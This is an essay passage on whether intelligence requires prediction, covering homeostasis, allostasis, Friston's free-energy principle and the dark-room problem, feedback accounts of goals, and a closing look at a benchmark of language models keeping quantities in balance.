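A definition that says an agent "acts on the prediction" requires a model that the agent itself uses, because an observer can read a model into anything that works. Thobani similarly argues that a genuine model makes predictions that guide its user's behaviour. One way to check for such a model is to change only the prediction and see whether the behaviour changes. If you convince someone that it won't rain, they will leave their umbrella at home. A doorstop has no prediction to change, and tampering with a thermostat's sensor would change its reading of the present temperature, not a forecast.

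An implicit prediction has to be a state of the agent that concerns a later event, affects what the agent does and can turn out to be wrong. Someone who reaches for an umbrella without thinking behaves as if rain were likely, but a doorstop could also be described as behaving as if the door will stay open. If behavior of this kind were enough, the term would exclude nothing.

### A perfect lookup table

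Chess programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. Their calculations could be used to make two tables. The first would give the number of moves to checkmate after each possible move, and a player using it would pick the quickest win. The second would list only the move that this player would make. Both tables would lead to the same perfect play, but only the first would contain predictions.

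The success and range readings treat the two players alike, but the decision reading does not, because it makes prediction part of the definition. Applying it therefore requires looking at how a system reaches its choices, which makes it less purely a definition by work than it first seemed. Some philosophers would object to looking inside. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system has a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs are organised like a human brain's, whatever produces them. The good regulator theorem can't settle the matter, because it concerns the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the regulator's internal structure, as Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

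A defender of prediction could say that the second table contains the results of earlier predictions, because the programmers' software worked backwards from checkmates to find where each move led. Conant and Ashby allowed for something like this, writing that someone may have built the model explicitly or it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". The defender's answer is a good one for tables and thermostats, and it credits the designer with the prediction. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win, the table would still list the old moves until somebody repeated the calculation.

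The answer works less well for evolution. A bacterium that changes direction when it loses a trail of food has a useful reaction, but nobody worked out in advance that it would be useful. Bacteria with worse reactions left fewer descendants. It is more natural to say that evolution can produce good reactions without prediction. If the bacterium's reaction counted as a prediction by the species that food will be distributed as it was in the past, a polar bear's white fur would count as a prediction of snow.

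The decision reading therefore has to exclude evolved reactions, however well they work. Few people would object to concluding that a bacterium isn't intelligent. They might hesitate more to say the same of an insect, or one of Brooks's robots, that used only reactions to cross a crowded room without touching anyone.

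## Maintaining an equilibrium

Some researchers think that intelligence begins with homeostasis, which even a bacterium maintains. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) describe an influential theory based on the assumption that organisms aim to maintain homeostasis in a changing and uncertain environment. On this view, perception and planning help keep an organism's internal state stable, much as a thermostat keeps a house's temperature stable, but in harder conditions.

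### Purpose as negative feedback

In the 1940s many scientists avoided explaining behaviour by its purpose, because this seemed to mean that a later event caused an earlier one. If a cat runs in order to catch a mouse, the catch hasn't happened yet, so it can't be what makes the cat run. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) avoided the problem by explaining purpose as negative feedback. Behaviour has a purpose in this sense when the gap between the present state and the goal controls it, and that gap exists while the behaviour is happening.

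Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between their current state and a goal.

Not every machine has a purpose of its own by this standard. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands aren't moving towards any final position. A target-seeking torpedo does have its own purpose, because it changes course according to where the target is. A snake's strike is harder to classify, since it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues include it by requiring only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, possibly before the movement starts, which is a much looser condition than continuous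 correction.

Feedback can also make errors worse. If a machine corrects half of its steering error at each step, an error of 1 metre shrinks to 0.5 metres and then to 0.25. If it instead corrects by two and a half times the error, it ends up 1.5 metres off on the other side, then 2.25 metres off on the first side, and eventually misses the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. As these patients bring a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely until the water spills.

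Rosenblueth and colleagues treated prediction as a refinement of purposeful behaviour, not a requirement for it. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. On their account an amoeba already has a purpose, so anyone who equates intelligence with this kind of purpose has to call both the amoeba and the torpedo intelligent.

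### A machine that rewired itself

If an engineer connects a torpedo's rudder backwards, the torpedo will keep steering away from its target. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who later proved the good regulator theorem with Conant, built a machine called the homeostat that could recover from this kind of fault.

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position determined the current that its unit sent to the other three, and those currents moved the other magnets. Some connections between the units made all four magnets settle in the middle and return there after a push, while others made a small movement grow until the magnets swung out of bounds.

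When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations, and they kept moving until the magnets stayed within bounds.

In a test with a single unit, Ashby twice reversed a connection. The next switch position restored stability the first time, but three positions failed before a fourth worked the second time. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached a setting that kept the joined magnets steady, then became unstable when he removed the fibre.

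The homeostat tries settings blindly and keeps the first one that works, which no thermostat can do. It counts as somewhat intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, because it reaches the same goal under conditions its designer never planned for. Under the decision reading it has no intelligence, because it predicts nothing.

Blind search is also slow in larger systems. If each unit had an even chance of finding a suitable setting, and all had to be right at once, four units would need 16 tries on average and twenty units would need about a million. The homeostat changes its settings only after a variable has exceeded its limits, which in a living body may be too late.

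### Correcting an error before it happens

*Allostasis* is regulation that prepares for a disturbance before it has changed the regulated quantity. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day, the animals' temperature fell significantly in the two hours after the injection. This drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

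The animals had learned to warm themselves when they noticed the signal. Ordinary feedback can't explain why they did so on the ninth day, because their temperature had not fallen. The warming could still be called a reaction to the signal, but the signal mattered to the animals only because of what usually followed it, and the warming weakened after several days without alcohol. An implicit prediction must be able to concern a later event, change what the body does, and turn out to be wrong, and this one did all three.

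Deciding whether to warm up early is like deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the alcohol would cool an animal by 2 °C and the early response warms it by 1.5 °C. With an injection, an animal that has prepared ends up 0.5 °C too cold instead of 2 °C. Without one, it ends up 1.5 °C too warm. If the probability of an injection is *p*, the average error is 1.5 − *p* for an animal that prepares and 2*p* for one that doesn't, so preparing is better when *p* is above one half.

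Theories of allostasis explain early responses by a temporary change in the set point. When the body anticipates cold, it raises its target temperature, and ordinary feedback then starts warming the body. Keramati and Gutkin object that this makes every early response a reflex. They predict that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming, which would be closer to choosing an action for its expected result.

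Even bacteria prepare for changes. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported that *E. coli* responds to warmth as if oxygen were about to run out. A bacterium swallowed by an animal warms from perhaps 25 °C to 37 °C and then reaches the gut, where there is almost no oxygen. When the researchers warmed bacteria without removing the oxygen, genes for living with oxygen still became less active. They then grew bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, and in fewer than 100 generations the bacteria had largely lost this response.

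A year later, Amir Mitchell, Yitzhak Pilpel and colleagues found a similar link between two sugars. *E. coli* passing through the gut meets lactose before maltose. Lactose partly switches on the bacterium's genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on those for digesting lactose. Strains grown for about 500 generations on lactose without maltose lost the early response.

These bacteria are a harder case than Conant and Ashby's cow, whose skin detects the same cold that would otherwise reach its blood. Lactose does not turn into maltose, and the means of digesting maltose are useless until maltose arrives. The bacterium's preparation therefore looks like a prediction that could turn out wrong, even though evolution produced it. This makes it harder to exclude all evolved reactions on the grounds that they contain no prediction.

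The definition could require more than prediction. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) argue in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* that cognition takes more than adaptive flexibility. An agent must also be able to detach itself from the present and consider what would happen in other circumstances. *E. coli* does not meet this condition, because it has one response attached to one expectation and so has no alternatives to compare. An animal that compared several ways of keeping warm would meet it. This condition is close to Agüera y Arcas's version of the decision reading. By this standard, keeping an equilibrium may be the origin of intelligence without being an example of it.

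### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* is the most ambitious attempt to derive intelligent behaviour from the need to stay in equilibrium. Its core quantity is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's model:

surprise = −ln P(observation | model)

An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.61. Surprise is the logarithmic score for forecasts with the sign reversed, so forecasters who improve their score reduce their surprise. Friston adds that an agent can also reduce surprise by acting. The term is technical, and a bacterium can be in a surprising state without feeling anything.

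"Model" is also a broad term in this theory, and includes the shape of the agent's body. Being on dry land is unsurprising for a land animal but, as Corcoran and colleagues put it, very surprising for a fish, which will die unless it gets back to the water.

A set point fits this scheme easily. Suppose an animal's model gives its body temperature a bell curve centred on 37 °C, with a standard deviation of half a degree. Compared with 37 °C, a temperature of 36 °C has 2 more units of surprise, and 35 °C has 8 more. The set point is the least surprising value, so an animal that keeps its average surprise low stays near 37 °C. An animal that only kept its temperature constant might do so at 30 °C.

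An agent usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. *Free energy* is a substitute that it can calculate from its observation and its current guess about the cause:

free energy = surprise + the error in the guess

The error is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Suppose a person has a fever on one night in ten. They wake up shivering on 80% of nights with a fever and 10% of nights without one. The probability of waking up shivering is therefore 17%, which gives a surprise of 1.77. If the person wakes up shivering and still thinks there is only a 10% chance of a fever, their free energy is 2.09. If they revise their guess to the correct figure, which is now 47%, their free energy falls to 1.77. It can't fall further while they keep shivering, but they can change what they observe by fetching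 a blanket.

The principle thus describes perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a system can behave as if it were minimising free energy without calculating it, and they regard it as an open question whether the principle is more than a useful way of describing behaviour. Such a description cannot show that an agent uses predictions, just as describing a thermostat as having beliefs cannot show that the thermostat predicts anything.

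### Why not sit in the dark?

One objection to the idea that organisms minimise surprise is that it seems to imply they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in it, yet most animals don't do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

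Friston replies that the objection confuses how varied the sensations are with how surprising they are to a particular agent. Variety is lowest in the dark room, but surprise also depends on what the agent expects. Suppose a person expects darkness 1% of the time and divides the other 99% equally among four kinds of outdoor scene. A cave-dwelling animal expects darkness 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the same four scenes. Their surprise at each moment is as follows.

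| Agent | In the dark room | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| Cave animal | 0.01 | 5.99 |

The person should leave and the cave animal should stay. Animals adapted to caves do exist, as Friston points out, and they behave accordingly.

This is a good answer to the objection as it stands, but everything in the table depends on the 1% and the 99%. Thornton illustrates the problem with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium, each of which minimises surprise according to its own rule for assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot finds it normal and does nothing. Another is surprised by areas without texture and moves away until it finds a tartan flag. A third recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. All of them obey the principle, so we can't predict what any robot will do from the principle alone.

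Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that someone must first decide what job the robots should do and over what period to average. Friston accepts that "agents minimise surprise" is a tautology, and compares it with natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He thinks the principle also explains how organisms minimise surprise, and in particular why they need perception.

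### Expectation or preference?

Someone who had spent a week in the dark room and still gave darkness a probability of 1% would be a poor forecaster. They ought to raise the figure, and once they had raised it far enough, the room would no longer surprise them and they would have no reason to leave. Friston's reply works only if some expectations persist despite the evidence against them, which is normal for preferences but would be a fault in a forecast.

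The psychologists Sun and Firestone develop this objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, citing the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that hunger in a dark room is entirely predictable because it gets worse and then you die. A thirsty person who expects to be drinking but isn't could remove the mismatch by finding water or by ceasing to expect it, which may well be easier. One could treat "I drink when I'm thirsty" as an expectation that can't be revised, but people do revise it when they are fasting or when the water is unsafe.

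In their reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept that their theory makes no essential distinction between desires and predictions. Organisms have optimistic expectations, such as having enough blood sugar even during a famine, and act to make them true. An agent's confidence in an expectation determines whether the agent acts to fulfil it or revises it. Organisms hold some bodily expectations very confidently from birth, but a hunger striker's political commitment can temporarily outrank them. The theory can also describe how goals change. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths but keeps getting poor results may gradually turn that goal into a more modest belief.

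This last point is an attraction, since expected utility theory takes preferences as given. But Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. A day of solitary meditation might be an optimistic forecast for an ascetic and a gloomy one for someone else. They also note that someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If confident predictions worked like goals, this pessimistic prediction would make the person drink more.

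Supporters of the theory sometimes use the language of preference too. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* includes an inborn aversion to low blood sugar among an agent's "prior beliefs". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences, and relies on "prior preferences" to make the agent leave the dark room.

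Anyone can turn preferences into expectations by giving each outcome a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. For the walker, a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, carrying an umbrella 8 and a soaking 0, so the conversion gives these outcomes "probabilities" of 88%, 12% and 0.004%. As intended, the least surprising outcome is the one the walker likes best. But to decide sensibly, the walker also needs the actual chance of getting soaked without an umbrella, which is 30%. A walker who used 0.004% as the forecast would leave the umbrella at home.

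So the reply does include preferences in the word "expectation". This is harmless in the mathematics, as long as the two kinds of expectation are kept separate. It matters for a definition of intelligence, because "intelligence is minimising surprise" sounds as if it is only about prediction, when it also covers everything the agent wants. A hiker whose temperature has fallen to 35 °C may correctly forecast that it will be 34 °C in an hour and still try to get it back to 37 °C.

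Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the principle with less reliance on built-in preferences. They argue that an agent minimising its errors over the long run should explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This gives an ignorant agent a good reason to leave the dark room. But it doesn't explain why someone rereads a favourite poem, or why a terminally ill patient takes the trip they have always dreamed of, which are both Sun and Firestone's counterexamples.

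### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin's *homeostatic reinforcement learning* keeps forecasts and set points apart. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and its set point, and the reward for an action as the reduction in that distance:

reward = distance before − distance after

Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If a body warms from 35 °C to 36 °C and then to 37 °C, it earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If it cools from 37 °C to 36 °C and then warms back to 37 °C, it earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. If it stays at 37 °C, it earns 0.

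Without the discount, the round trip would earn exactly 0, and so would a trip to 20 °C and back, because every loss on the way out would return as a gain on the way home. The discount is what makes the excursion a bad idea. For a discount of 0.9, some algebra turns the total reward into

starting distance − 0.1 × (distance after step 1 + 0.9 × distance after step 2 + ...)

Since the animal can't change its starting distance, it gets the largest reward by keeping the later distances small, especially the earliest ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discounting of this kind, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point. This gives reward a physiological meaning. Psychologists had often reasoned in a circle, defining reward as whatever animals seek and then explaining what animals seek by its reward.

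The theory also covers several needs at once. Keramati and Gutkin raise the shortfall in each quantity to a power *n*, add the results and take the *m*th root. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a unit of food is worth 3 to an animal that is two units short of food, and 1 to an animal that is one unit short. If the second animal is also two units short of water, the same food is worth 0.12. This fits experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food, and others in which one strong need suppresses interest in the rest.

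In simulations by Keramati and Gutkin, animals learned by trial and error without the danger of having to experience a fatal condition, such as a lethal temperature, to learn that it was bad. Each of 100,000 simulated animals started 30 units from the set point and took 1,500 steps. Every step away from the set point brought a small punishment, so the animals turned back early, and none got more than 61 units away.

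Even the reward for drinking water involves prediction. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce the body's needs, and rewards the animal immediately, based on that estimate. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

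Other researchers have since applied the theory to eating habits, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, and to the brain's response to salt, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. By Carnap's standards, it is a fruitful account of how a body's needs can guide what an animal learns. But it doesn't cover everything that animals find rewarding. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin had to give rich food a bonus unrelated to the body's needs, and their simulated animals then settled above the set point.

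The theory can explain why an animal would leave an ordinary dark room, because the animal gets hungry and earns a reward by going out to eat. Sun and Firestone describe a "Homeostatic Room", which has a thermostat, a drip that supplies the right balance of nutrients, and equipment to meet every other bodily need. Someone who cared only about their set points would get a reward of 0 for every hour they stayed and a slightly negative reward for stepping out into the cold. Most people would leave anyway, so they must want something besides keeping their bodies at these set points.

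## Pursuing goals beyond equilibrium

Someone who leaves the Homeostatic Room to climb a mountain will be colder, hungrier and more tired than if they had stayed. This looks like a different kind of behaviour from a thermostat's. Arguably, though, the climber is closing a gap between a current state and a target, as a thermostat does, and only the target is unusual.

### Any target as a gap

If a climber is at 1,200 metres and the summit is at 4,000, the gap is 2,800 metres. Climbing reduces it, just as heating reduces the gap between a cold room and 20 °C. You can also define a gap for targets that have no natural scale. If the gap is 1 while a novel is unfinished and 0 once it is finished, writing the novel closes it.

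*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes a philosophical tradition, going back to Rosenblueth and colleagues, that explains goals by two features of behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances on the way. A falcon can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and turns when the prey turns. A human body stays at 37 °C in different climates and after a sudden chill. Since both behaviours are plastic and persistent, this tradition doesn't need separate theories for reaching a goal and maintaining a state.

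Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, takes a similar approach to whole physical systems. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a much larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so after disturbances. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly replacing its current guess *x* with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

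If the guess is 1, the next one is 1.004, and the guesses rise until they reach 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and the guesses fall back to 1.414. A starting guess of −1 leads to −1.414 and 0 never changes, so the basin of 1.414 excludes some numbers, although the essay says that any starting number will do.

A team of builders shut in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system. If someone takes down a few walls overnight, the team rebuilds them the next day. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system too, although a barrier would stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together can cope with more disturbances than the ball alone. Flint considers this a difference of degree. A satellite is not an optimizing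 system, because if you nudge it into a new orbit it stays there.

On this view, the thermostat and the mountaineer also differ only in degree. The argument is sound within its scope, but the definition is too broad to serve as a definition of intelligence, and Flint doesn't present it as one. It includes trees, which regrow lost branches, and it doesn't require a system to predict anything.

### Goals that fit badly

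Flint also discusses someone who is working to make money, and notes that this goal has no upper bound. One could set a target of a billion dollars, but a person who only wanted to close that gap would stop at a billion. One could instead define a gap that shrinks forever without closing, such as

1 / (1 + wealth in millions of dollars)

More money always makes this gap smaller, so the gap ranks amounts of money correctly, but it ranks gambles incorrectly. Suppose someone with $1 million can bet it all on a coin toss that leaves them with either nothing or $3 million. A person who wants the most money on average should accept, because the average outcome is $1.5 million. A person who wants the smallest gap on average should refuse, because the gap is 0.5 now and would be either 1 or 0.25 after the toss, an average of 0.625. For both people to always make the same choices, the gap would have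 to shrink by the same amount with every extra dollar. Such a gap has no smallest value, so there is no set point.

Other goals need to be achieved only once. An hour after reaching the summit, a mountaineer is perhaps 300 metres below it and does nothing to close the gap. Defining the target as "having climbed the mountain" instead of "being at the top" accounts for this behaviour, but that target stays met once it is reached, so the mountaineer has nothing left to regulate.

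Some goals are also about the path taken. A helicopter would get the mountaineer to 4,000 metres but would not satisfy someone who wants to climb the north face without bottled oxygen. One could make the whole ascent the target, so that only some ways of reaching the top count. But negative feedback works by correcting errors, and if the climber uses oxygen halfway up, no later action can correct that. A walk around a lake is even harder to describe as closing a gap, because the walker finishes where they started.

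One can still treat all these goals as gaps by including the past in the description of the present state. But "closing a gap" then means little more than "doing what one set out to do", and the comparison with a thermostat explains much less.

### Goals whose object does not exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that to reach a goal, a system needs "some signals from the goal" at some time. One objection to this feedback account is that people pursue things that don't exist. Explorers may spend years looking for a lost city that never existed, and such a city can't send signals. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), though he also called it "highly original and provocative". He later proposed that purposeful behaviour involves a desire and a belief that the behaviour will help to satisfy it, either of which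 may be unconscious.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that there was little in their earlier paper to which he did not "emphatically object". Among other things, he objected to their definition of behaviour and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They continued to judge a system's purpose by its behaviour and not by anyone's intentions. In an example that Tugby takes from the reply, a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer never meant it to be. Judging purpose by behaviour is reasonable for a weapon that hits somebody, but less useful for the explorers, because their wandering through the jungle would fit many other purposes.

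The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed this difficulty with the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. If no mouse ever appears, what makes the cat's goal a mouse and not a bird? According to Tugby, the most promising answer for a supporter of the feedback account is to appeal to what the cat would have done in other circumstances, such as chasing a mouse if one had come out.

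This answer also has problems. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, though it had been waiting for one. Conversely, it would have gone to a bowl of cream if one had appeared, though it wasn't crouching there for cream. One could exclude cases involving an obstacle, but a list of every possible obstacle would never end. If an obstacle is defined as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the answer reduces to the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no such analysis can work, but suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do and is distinct from the fact that they would do it.

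Missing objects are easier to account for under the decision reading, because expected utility depends on what the agent considers likely. If the cat gains 10 units of utility from catching a mouse and loses 1 by waiting an hour, waiting is worthwhile whenever the cat thinks its chance of catching one in that hour is better than 10%, whether or not there is a mouse in the house.

Changing what the cat expects is a better test of its goal than producing a bowl of cream. If it is waiting for a mouse, it should stop when it sees the last mouse leave by another hole, but stay when it sees you pour away the last of the cream. This won't settle every case, since a cat might have several reasons for crouching, but it shows what prediction adds to an account of goals. We can explain a thermostat without prediction because the temperature it responds to is always present.

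### Disturbing a system after it succeeds

Disturbing a system after it reaches its target is a practical way to tell what kind of goal it has. The system may restore the target state, move on to something else or go further.

A thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. If you open a window and the room cools to 17 °C, the thermostat turns the heating on. If you warm the room to 23 °C with another heater, the thermostat keeps its own heating off until the room cools.

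A mountaineer moves on to new goals after reaching the summit. If they slip back 50 metres shortly before the top, they will climb those 50 metres again, but if it happens on the way home, they will be glad if they are unhurt and keep going down. Next summer they may choose another mountain.

A firm that maximises profit is harder to identify. Suppose it can sell *q* units a day at a price of 100 − *q* dollars each, and each unit costs $20 to make. Its daily profit is *q*(80 − *q*) dollars, which peaks at $1,600 when it makes 40 units. Another firm in the same market wants only $1,200 a day, which it can get by making 20 units. The table gives each firm's output after various changes.

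| Change | Output of maximising firm | Output of firm that wants $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| A tax of $300 a day | 40 | 30 |
| A grant of $500 a day | 40 | 10 |
| Cost per unit falls to $10 | 45 | about 16 |

The firm that wants $1,200 works harder after a loss and less hard after a windfall, much like a thermostat. The maximising firm ignores both because it is already making as much as it can. It responds only when cheaper production lets it earn more. An observer who tried only taxes and grants might conclude that this firm had no interest in money, so the test has to include new opportunities.

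The result also depends on what the observer measures and for how long. A mountaineer who wants to climb all fourteen 8,000-metre peaks moves on from each one, but is still pursuing a single longer goal. An observer who measured the temperature in the mountaineer's tent would see the same person restore its warmth every night. A system that doesn't respond to a disturbance after reaching its apparent target may never have had that target, so it helps to disturb the system before it gets there too. The test can't be used on Scheffler's cat because the cat never catches its mouse.

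None of the three results is a sign of intelligence. A bacterium swimming up a trail of nutrients keeps going further as long as the concentration rises. Maintaining an equilibrium can take a great deal of intelligence, as when doctors keep a premature baby's temperature, breathing and blood sugar steady.

### The size of a goal

The size of a goal may indicate intelligence even if its kind doesn't. The biologist Michael Levin measures an agent by its *cognitive light cone*, the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything a flash of light could reach. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) say that a bacterium has a small cone because it tracks only the sugar around it. A human can buy sugar for a cake, but can also work to stabilise world food prices over the next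 century, a goal that extends beyond their lifetime.

A single cell's goals cover a few thousandths of a millimetre, and its memory and anticipation last minutes. Cells that share electrical signals can pursue much larger goals, such as rebuilding the lost limb of an axolotl, a kind of salamander. Pezzulo and Levin start from a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and find examples of it throughout biology. One example is a tubule in a newt's kidney, which normally has a wall of eight to ten cells. When researchers gave newts extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed the wall. When the cells were enormous, a single one bent around on itself to form the tube.

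The cone doesn't separate new goals from equilibria. Pezzulo and Levin's most ambitious human example, stable food prices, is itself an equilibrium. It is demanding because someone has to foresee harvests, wars and changes in diet, and influence people they will never meet. Pezzulo and Levin accordingly describe progress in living things as a growing ability to predict and control events further away in space and time, which fits the decision reading well.

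The cone is hard to use as a measure, however, because its many dimensions, including memory, the variety of available means and the complexity of the goal, need not increase together. A honey bee can navigate over long distances but may look only a short way ahead in time, so it is unclear whether its cone is larger or smaller than that of an animal that plans further ahead but stays closer to home. Measuring size alone would also favour trees. A giant sequoia grows for centuries and recovers from losing branches, so its goal lasts far longer than any bee's. Counting prediction and variety of means would correct this, but the measure would then depend mainly on them, not on the size of the goal.

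Pezzulo and Levin also want a definition to include finding new problems, which they call scalability. They illustrate it with a cook who has only milk, flour and heat. Flat dough can become bread or noodles, and heated milk can become yogurt. The bread can then become crumbs, and the yogurt can become a marinade, so every new dish is also a new ingredient. No set point describes this process, because nobody could have specified the later dishes at the start.

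### Seeking variety

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz et al., 2024) proposes a goal that has no target state. Its agents try to keep their possible future paths as varied as they can, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. The measure of variety is entropy, which for equally likely paths is the logarithm of their number.

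Suppose an agent has three steps ahead of it and can normally move in four directions at each step. It will starve after the first step unless it spends that step eating. If it moves instead, it has only four possible paths, which gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If it eats, it has sixteen possible paths over the next two steps, which gives an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77. Eating gives the higher entropy, so the agent should eat even though food brings it no reward.

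In this view, an animal looks after its body so that it can go on exploring, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory it explores to get back to its set points. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulated agent kept a pole balanced on a cart, but it swung the pole and moved around much more than an agent rewarded only for keeping the pole up.

The theory readily explains why someone would leave the Homeostatic Room, which has few paths, but it explains less well where they would go. The mountaineer wants to climb one particular face, and the student who trains for years to be a doctor gives up many other careers. An agent that only wanted variety would have no reason to prefer medicine to an equally varied life in another career. Seeking variety could be one of people's goals, or a sensible policy for someone who doesn't yet know what they want, but it doesn't explain why people commit to a particular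 goal.

### Staying alive and having a goal

Several researchers try to connect goals of this kind with survival. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) describes goals as temporary attractors, states that an organism heads towards for a while, linked as means and ends to maintaining the organism. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) describes a hierarchy of drives that begins with self-preservation and, in humans, extends to creativity and ambition. These accounts help to explain why a goal can disappear once someone has achieved it. But a goal that arose from the need to survive need not aim at survival. Ambition may exist because it helped our ancestors to survive, yet an ambitious climber may knowingly risk death to reach a summit.

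López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate survival from agency more sharply by distinguishing four conditions that biologists often conflate. A system is *autonomous* if it rebuilds the parts that sustain it, as a cell does with its membrane and enzymes. It is *goal-directed* if it acts in ways that favour its own survival. It has *agency* only if it also anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. It is *open-ended* if it can change what it measures, what it can do and even the standards by which it counts as surviving. They don't treat these conditions as successive stages of evolution.

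One objection to definitions that equate agency with returning to a preferred state is that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all have stable or recurrent behaviour. The thermostat's standard of success comes from whoever set the dial, while the cell's comes from its own need to keep existing. On this view, even a cell that maintains itself is not an agent unless it also anticipates.

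This use of "agent" is much narrower than the usual one in AI, which doesn't require anticipation. It puts the dividing line in nearly the same place as the decision reading, and for a similar reason. It may still include quite simple creatures, since *E. coli* prepares for maltose when it meets lactose. The theory also starts from living things that must maintain themselves, so it's unclear how it applies to a chess program that anticipates many moves ahead but doesn't have to survive.

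### Language models asked to keep a balance

Maintaining an equilibrium requires a different policy from maximising something, and an agent can confuse the two. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep performing balancing tasks over many steps. At each step the model received the current figures, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

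In one task, a model had to keep a single quantity near a target. The quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model could add to it but not subtract from it. The model got a small reward for adding, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it got a penalty of 10 for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

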